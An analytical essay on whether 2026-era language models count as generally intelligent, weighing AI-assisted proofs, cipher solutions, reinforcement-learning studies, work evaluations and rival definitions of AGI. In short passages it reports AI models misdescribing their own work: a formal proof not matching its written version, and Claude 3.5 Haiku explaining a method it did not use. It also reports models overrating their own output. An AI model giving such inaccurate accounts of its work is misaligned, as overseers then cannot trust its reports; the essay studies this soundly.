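These experiments show that networks can do more than look up stored text. Othello-GPT played correctly from an opening it had never seen, and the addition network learned to do thousands of sums that were not in its training data. The Othello and chess experiments also show that a network can do more than track which symbols tend to follow which. When researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board but left the list of moves the same, its predictions changed to match the edited board. Gilestro uses findings like these to argue against crude accounts of language models as mimics.

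The results don't show that any particular answer from a large model comes from a general procedure. One model may calculate some answers, recall others and piece the rest together from local rules. So it is still reasonable to suspect that, for many of their abilities, language models join fragments well enough for most purposes. Researchers can test this suspicion one ability at a time, by editing the internal information that a general procedure would use or by forcing the model off the usual route.

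Searle's objection also remains, since he could call a board in the activations one more set of symbols in the Chinese room.

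## Results and failures of models at work

Networks can calculate, but a large model might still answer most questions by joining remembered fragments. Unsolved problems are a harder test of this possibility. If nobody has written a proof of a theorem, no model can have trained on one, so a model must produce a correct proof by some means other than retrieval. The proof may combine ideas that people published separately, but human proofs do that too.

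Proofs are also unusually easy to judge. A mathematician or a model can write one in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called a kernel then checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic, so fluent writing doesn't affect the result.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Those zeros control how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that for any x above 2,657 this estimate is wrong by less than √x × ln(x) / (8π), which is about 550 when x is a million.

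*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof developed from Stepanov's method, which limits how many points a curve can have. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If we can build a polynomial of degree 3,000 that is zero at every point on the curve, with each zero repeated at least 30 times, the curve has at most 100 points. This kind of argument proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, but the ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

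Alpöge's part was also large. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude's suggestion came late. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. So the proof is poor evidence of what Claude could do alone. But Alpöge also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, so those parts are unlikely to have come from him.

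They didn't come from a finished human proof either. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

Alpöge's proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers come with proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

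Trial and error could account for the proof's accuracy, but not for its plan. An unreliable writer can produce correct work by trying again until a reliable checker accepts it. The proof has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (a lemma is a minor result that helps to prove a bigger one). If a model proved each one correctly on one attempt in five, it would need about four million attempts, which a large company could afford. The kernel can check whether a lemma's proof is valid, but not whether the lemma will help with the Riemann hypothesis. Someone or something had to choose lemmas that would fit together, and by Alpöge's account Claude did much of the choosing.

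It is harder to say how original the plan was. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the problem partly because solving it should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Gilestro asks sceptics to set their standards in advance, and Tao's remark provides one. The theta-lift idea sounds like such a connection. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A prose version ran past 250,000 pages, and nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Until someone can, a critic may reasonably suspect that it contains few new ideas and a very large amount of skilled work combining existing ones.

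### Answers that experts did not expect

OpenAI's results from the same autumn involved less human guidance. The company released hundreds of them on 6 October, and most came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report that Torres summarises. One was a new way to compute the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, needs about n log n operations for n samples. OpenAI's method needs slightly fewer, but Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls it faster only in a very theoretical sense.

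On 24 November OpenAI proved that such improvements can reduce the work to about n√(log n) operations and no further, ignoring very small extra factors. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result applies to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available. For about a million samples, log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the work per sample would fall from 20 units to 4.5. These figures leave out constant factors. Vitalik Buterin (2026) points out in *What AI math is like* that in most of the new algorithms these factors are so large that the method would never be faster on any problem of practical size.

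The "no fewer" half is more interesting for the imitation question. A model might find a faster method by trying many circuits and keeping the best, but there are infinitely many circuits, so trying them can't show that none does better. Showing that takes an argument that covers every circuit. An outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the Lean version of OpenAI's proof.

In the same release, OpenAI settled how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) must grow with their size. With the school method, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by 8, or 2³. Mathematicians had looked since the 1960s for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. It is 9/4, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, and says he had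 never expected proving that it exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

A model that simply gave the answer experts were most likely to write would have said 2. Goldstein distinguished predicting what people will say from working out what is true, and here the two led to different answers. The underlying network may still have been predicting text, but the whole system, with its later training and time to reason, was evidently not limited to the opinions in its training data.

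Other results look more like carrying out a known plan. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down after a smooth start. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, then used AI heavily to prove a stronger version. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that their proof follows one of the paths people had expected. They build an approximate solution by computer and then show that an exact one lies nearby.

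Three researchers, whose paper Torres summarises, found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's own solution didn't match the written proof that came with it. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by one method and then described a different one, the method taught in schools. A model's explanation may be an imitation even when its result is sound.

### Old letters in cipher

Unsolved historical ciphers provide a similar test outside mathematics, since a model can't retrieve a solution that nobody has found. In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported, in *‘Mixed feelings’*, that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of these ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had used AI to solve most of the list since mid-September.

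A plausible letter invented by a model would rarely fit the cipher. In the simplest kind of cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, so there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, or 2⁸⁸. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information and a letter of ordinary English about 1, so each additional letter of the message rules out about 12 of every 13 remaining wrong keys. After roughly 25 letters, usually only the true key is left. Real diplomatic ciphers have extra symbols for names and common words, so they need longer messages, but the same reasoning applies. Someone who finds a key that turns several pages into sensible French has almost certainly found the right one.

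Persistence also helps in decoding, and a model can try far more guesses than a person, so its success may owe as much to trying many guesses as to insight. Even so, deciding which guesses are worth trying takes some reasoning, especially when the writer misspelt words or the clerk made mistakes.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of reasoning models' skill comes from reinforcement learning. If this training creates new abilities, instead of drawing out ones the base model already had, the 2026 results don't show what text prediction can achieve.

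Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose there are only two problems, and training makes a model very good at the first but also makes it stop using the approach that sometimes solved the second.

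| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average with one attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models of up to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better with many. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, one base model given 1,024 attempts solved four problems that its trained version never solved, and the trained version solved none that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to use reasoning they already had, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

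But with so many attempts, a model can find the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' successful answers to hard problems, and found sound reasoning for most of those problems. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing has almost no chance of working. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts.

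The amount of training matters too. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems. Its success on a single attempt rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles, and it learned some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. However, the developers of the starting model had already trained it on answers from a stronger reasoning model, so the experiment can't show how much of the result came from predicting ordinary text.

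Part of the dispute depends on what it means to have an ability. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes, but strengthening individual steps can let the model solve problems it had practically never solved before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 10 per cent of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem about 35 per cent of the time. One can say that training drew out ten abilities the base model already had, or that it created a new ability to solve the whole problem.

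It makes little practical sense to say that, with enough luck, the base model could have written a proof with 819,000 parts. The 2025 experiments also used models far smaller than those behind the 2026 results. Text prediction seems to supply many of the steps, and training for outcomes seems to make models reliable enough to link them together.

### When nobody supplies the check

Models look much less impressive in ordinary research work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

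The mistakes were mainly errors of judgment rather than slips. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model with that preference can't reliably improve a report by writing ten versions and picking one, because it may not pick the best.

Epoch AI's standard is demanding, and a capable newcomer might also fall short of it in the first week. Two of the Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The study is also one organisation's view of its own kind of work. But the difference between the two leading models is hard to dismiss, because it barely showed in their benchmark scores.

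*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from the month before, seems to point the other way. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or the expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task, meaning that it got as far with about 43 per cent as much. The best model's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On this trend, the best model six months earlier would have been little more than half as efficient as the best expert.

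*TasteVal* counts against the view that models can only carry out instructions, because choosing the next experiment is often considered a matter of taste and the part of research that machines would find hardest. However, its tasks must include some measure of progress, since an efficiency ratio can't be calculated without one. A model that can see whether its last experiment helped can use that result to choose the next one. Epoch AI's reports on what matters in a set of data offer the writer no such signal.

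In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. An obvious reason is how models are trained. A program can mark a million answers to mathematical problems, but judging a strategy document requires a person's opinion or another model's, which costs more and may reward writing that merely sounds convincing.

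### Two readings of uneven ability

Williams gives two interpretations of the Riemann result. It could mean that AI is close to the superintelligence that some researchers have long warned about. Or the intelligence needed for the result may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

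*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits the second reading, perhaps better than he intended, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Current models are clearly broader. The model that decoded a Napoleonic letter also scores close to perfect on unfamiliar games. If their skills are narrow, they are narrow in an unusual way, since they cover nearly every subject in which someone can check the answer.

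Models' uneven results may also reflect a different kind of general intelligence. People are uneven too, but we seldom notice because we design jobs and exams around what people find easy and hard. A mind that had read most of the web but never worked in an office might well find it easier to write a proof than to summarize a meeting well. On this view, models do poorly on some tasks because those tasks suit a different kind of mind.

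Some of the gap may come from how people count successes. In mathematics a model can fail a hundred times without anyone seeing, because a checker picks out the attempt that worked. If a model solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts, 300 attempts with a checker will produce a solution 95 per cent of the time. Someone who has to rely on a single attempt by the same model, and can't tell whether it is right, gets a solution 1 per cent of the time. Nobody has published how many failed attempts most of the 2026 proofs took, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap this explains.

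Too few attempts can't explain all of the failures, because more attempts wouldn't have helped models that failed to recognise the better report, and recognising good work is a large part of most jobs. Epoch AI's findings fit the second reading, that models are strong mainly where answers can be checked. *TasteVal* shows that this area includes some work that seemed to require judgement, and the area is expanding quickly. If developers find ways to score more kinds of work, models could become good at nearly everything people do, and the second reading would still be true of how they got there.

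The record contains little evidence about models' own aims, because people chose nearly all of the problems. A small exception occurred after Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis earlier in 2026. Claude failed, but along the way it found a different new result, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This showed more initiative than the request called for, but a helpful research assistant would do the same, and developers train chat models to be helpful assistants.

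## What researchers conclude, and by which definition of general intelligence

Experts who know this record disagree about whether it amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine whose abilities are general, not narrow. Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the G stands for "general".

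Expert judgement is useful because an expert can weigh a proof, a bad report and a measurement inside a network against each other, which no benchmark does. But an expert's verdict on AGI depends on what they mean by the term. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) warned that people in business and government talk about AGI as if everyone agreed on its meaning, while AI researchers dispute whether it has a coherent meaning.

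### Judging machines as we judge people

The best-known argument that AGI has arrived appeared in Nature in February 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Two philosophers, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case. They define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance in them). In their view it has no exact threshold, so they compare models with clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't, however well they calculate. We credit a stranger with general intelligence after some conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside the stranger's head, and they think we should treat machines the same way.

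In Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, the second is Olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They judged that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the second tier. The autumn's proofs strengthen their case, though people chose the problems and guided the search for the Riemann hypothesis proof.

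Their answer to the objection that models have no body is fairly persuasive. They argue that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. But Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that they start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost every cognitive task a human can. If controlling a body is partly a cognitive task, the alien could be intelligent without meeting that definition.

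Another objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of skill at chess, but Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so by his definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

Chen and his colleagues excuse models' invented facts on the ground that people have false memories too. A commenter answered that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This is a better objection than saying that models make mistakes, because researchers could measure how predictable the errors are. To credit a system with a world model, Chen and his colleagues ask only that it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. That standard is harder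 to meet than it sounds. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes in Manhattan would fail it, because it gave excellent directions only until the researchers forced it to take detours.

Their reply about goals matters most for convergence. They argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, because an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter, found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations. Accepting this condition answers much of the convergence question by definition, because a system without goals of its own could then never count as generally intelligent.

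### From behaviour to mind

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the Nature argument assumes functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He finds this circular for language models, because engineers build them to produce the same signs of thought that serve as the argument's evidence. He would conclude only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law.

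Philosophers more often call the view he describes behaviourism. Functionalists also care about the roles that internal states play, so they can deny that Block's conversation machine is intelligent. Chen and his colleagues don't need either view, because they treat behaviour as evidence that accumulates but can mislead.

The charge of circularity is strongest against tests that a convincing manner can pass, such as a five-minute chat, and weak where something other than a reader's impression decides whether an answer is right. Salvaggio partly concedes this for programming, since code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The charge is also weak for a proof that a proof checker has verified. His argument is stronger for tasks such as consoling a lonely person, where he thinks presence matters and words alone can't supply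 it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more careful version of the objection on Daily Nous. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing fakes. Likewise, knowing how engineers built a language model is a reason to infer less from what it writes. This is reasonable, and it leaves room for other evidence, since the shopper can cut the fruit open. Maudlin said that output alone could never convince him, because it matters how a system produces it. The experiments that edited the board inside Othello networks provide evidence about this.

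Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He argues that we already know a model's behaviour comes from statistical optimisation of token prediction, which explains it without any intelligence. He says that establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. But no physical system, including a brain, could pass that test once somebody understood how it worked. Vannacci treats people differently because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but that seems to be a fact about the concept's history and not about machines. "Token prediction" also describes only what training rewards, not how a network does it.

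### Grounds for saying no

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his colleagues of weakening the term AGI by dropping its earlier requirement of reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions. They describe a study in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people frequently withheld judgement, while models tended to answer confidently.

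They also listed long chains of reasoning as a weakness of current models, which is hard to maintain after the Riemann proof. Their view that models' mathematics mostly recombines existing techniques is easier to defend, because nobody can yet say how new the ideas in that proof are. Gary Marcus, the best-known critic of the three, was still not satisfied in September. According to AGI Society, he answered Huang by pointing to ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, and said a system should manage at least eight of them.

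Mitchell objects mainly that models' abilities are uneven. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she accepts that models have won olympiad gold medals and helped to solve long-standing problems. But a person who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do school mathematics, whereas a model's skill at one task is a much poorer guide to its skill at a similar one. She thinks the tests hide this unevenness. A network in a 2018 paper classified skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers in the photographs, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. Exams written for people are also designed for candidates who haven't memorised large parts of the internet.

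Mitchell concludes that whatever internal models of the world these systems have, they are not like ours. This is milder than a flat denial, and Chen and his colleagues, who call machine intelligence alien, could agree with it. She also describes a proposal to think of language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a market, that gives people access to what others have learned. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is a rational agent. The comparison fits a base model fairly well, but it fits GPT-6 Astra less well, because that model wrote a program to check its own predictions in an unfamiliar game.

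In *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, Landymore reports a version of the argument from neuroscience by Benjamin Riley, who runs Cognitive Resonance. Brain scans show that language and mathematics use different regions of the brain. People who have lost their language can often still solve mathematical problems, follow non-verbal instructions and understand other people's emotions. Riley concludes that we have little reason to expect better language models to think.

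Riley's argument requires that a system can't learn to think by predicting language, but the findings show only that a mind can think without language. Karvonen's network learned to track the board from written chess moves alone, which are a record of people thinking about chess. Landymore also quotes the engineering professor David Cropley, who used a formula to argue that a language model's creativity can't exceed an average person's. This is wrong as a general limit, because an average person could not have suggested the theta lifts in the Riemann proof, though it might still hold for fiction.

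Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), a short statement by roboticists, rejects Turing's idea that language without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence. Its title recalls Brooks's 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess". ChatGPT easily writes the sonnet that Turing imagined asking a machine for, but the roboticists still regard language models as very sophisticated calculators for words. Elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require language, but a separate argument is needed to show that fluent language can occur without intelligence.

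Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, raised different objections in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next word doesn't count as one because it isn't aimed at changing anything in the world. He also said that models don't learn from what happens to them in use. The first point is right about base models, but developers now train models heavily on outcomes. The second is still a reasonable objection, since Astra improved within each game by keeping notes while its network stayed the same.

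Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has changed his goal for AI more than his opinion of language models. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) rejects human intelligence as the goal, because people aren't general either. An ordinary computer can easily beat even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever. LeCun and his coauthors would instead measure how fast a system learns new and useful tasks. They expect the best results from world models that predict an abstract state of the world instead of words or pixels.

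Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough, and a count supports them. Suppose a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits. It could then learn at most 2 to the power 10¹⁵ different rules. But there are 2 to the power 2⁶⁰ rules that give a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts, and 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸, so the brain could learn almost none of them. The same limit applies to any computer with similar storage, so the count gives no reason to think machines are less general than people.

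Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat LeCun's argument that a model's errors multiply as it writes. The same arithmetic makes a long Tower of Hanoi solution likely to contain a mistake, but it assumes that nothing corrects mistakes along the way. People now seldom use models for hard problems without some way to correct them. In the Riemann proof, for example, a checker rejected the faulty steps.

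### One system under three definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Bengio, Omohundro and Marcus. They take ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weight them equally, and test models on tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Google DeepMind proposed its own set of ten abilities in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

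*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5's simple average is 57 per cent, but the geometric mean of its ten scores (the tenth root of their product) is zero because it scores zero for memory storage. Raising that score to a tenth of full marks would increase the simple average to 58 per cent and the geometric mean to 49 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting all ten scores.

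OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

The table applies three of these definitions to GPT-6 Astra, with benchmark scores from AGI Society.

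| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth and sufficient depth (Chen and his colleagues) | 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4; near-perfect play in unfamiliar games; an 1809 cipher | Met |
| A well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency (Hendrycks and colleagues) | At most 90% if the network can't store new memories | Not met |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41.4% on AutomationBench; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not shown |

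The second verdict depends on what counts as memory. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when software carried its reasoning forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) takes the strict view. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably agree, since they regard long inputs as a workaround that hides the missing ability. Someone who counts a notebook as part of its owner's memory might disagree.

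Aguilera Briones (2026) did a similar exercise in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim that AGI had arrived held only under a definition based on performance. It failed under Chollet's definition, partly because the best competition entry of 2025 had solved just 24 per cent of the private ARC puzzles. Astra has since learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people typically need, so the result under Chollet's definition should be reassessed, even though the definition itself hasn't changed.

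### What the surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded, about a fifth of them students, and 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation. The Decoder reported that 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered every current approach, not just language models, though people often quote the result as a verdict on them. A respondent could also have answered "unlikely" while expecting AGI soon from a new approach. Later events can't easily show whether the respondents were right, because developers have both scaled up their methods and changed them.

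In autumn 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had arrived. Of the 231 who answered its questions on AGI, 45 per cent thought this likely and 49 per cent unlikely. An expert who expected AGI by 2030, but also expected decades of argument about whether it was really AGI, would have had to answer "unlikely".

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, also from 2023, shows how much wording can matter. In two median forecasts that Aguilera Briones cites, the researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and that labour would be fully automated by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because jobs consist of tasks. None of these respondents had seen the results of 2026, and those surveyed in 2023 hadn't seen reasoning models.

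### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

We can test whether a dispute is about words by banning the disputed word and seeing what disagreement remains. Hassabis and LeCun both accept that people can learn many kinds of things, and that these are a tiny fraction of everything computable, so that part of their dispute mostly disappears without the word "general". *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the Nature commentary, similarly treats "human-level intelligence" as a mix of related abilities that models have in one sense and lack in another. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using AGI as the field's guiding goal.

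Other disagreements are about facts and would remain even if researchers stopped using the term "general intelligence". Mitchell thinks models' strange failures have persisted as the models improved, which researchers can check by counting the failures. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think models fail to detect when evidence is thin. Other factual questions are whether a system can keep learning from its own experience for months, as Sutton and Hendrycks would require, and whether LeCun's world models will overtake systems that predict words.

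Salvaggio's claim that a model only behaves as if it knew the law is harder to classify. He may mean that the model is careless about whether its statements are true, and a law firm using it would notice that fairly quickly. Or he may mean that it lacks an inner state of knowing, in which case nothing about its performance at work could prove him wrong.

The dispute about goals is partly about the meaning of "intelligence" and partly about facts. Sutton and Conner count goals as part of intelligence, and Chen and his colleagues don't. If they all stopped using the word, they could probably agree that today's agents mostly act when a user gives them a task. They would still have to find out whether that will be true of more capable agents.
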